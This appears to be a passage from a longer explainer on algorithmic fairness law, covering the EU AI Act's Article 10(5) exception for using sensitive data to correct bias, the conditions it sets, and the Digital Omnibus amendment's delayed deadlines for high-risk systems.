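European data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The restricted categories do not include sex, age or nationality as such. Amsterdam could therefore reweight its records by nationality without relying on an exception for sensitive data, but a developer who wanted to correct for ethnic origin would need one.

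The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, created such an exception in Article 10(5). It allows the provider of a high-risk AI system to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Correction can include changes to training, so the exception can cover weights or a penalty as well as tests. The provider must meet several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
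- The provider limits reuse of the data, protects them with measures such as pseudonyms, and controls who has access.
- Nobody passes the data on to other parties.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed the data.

The exception permits only the processing of data. EU equality law determines whether a lender may set different cut-offs for people of different ethnic origin. The deletion rule could make later checks harder. Amsterdam's gap reversed after the city thought it had corrected it, and a developer working with ethnic data in the same position might already have deleted the data needed to notice the reversal.

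An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026. The European Commission's original proposal would have extended the exception to AI systems that are not high-risk, and to organizations that use a system rather than build it. The final law can differ from the proposal, so anyone who wants to rely on the wider exception should check the adopted wording.

The amendment also delayed the duties for high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits. Bommasani and colleagues expected those duties to apply to systems like pymetrics' from August 2, 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are December 2, 2027 for these uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.
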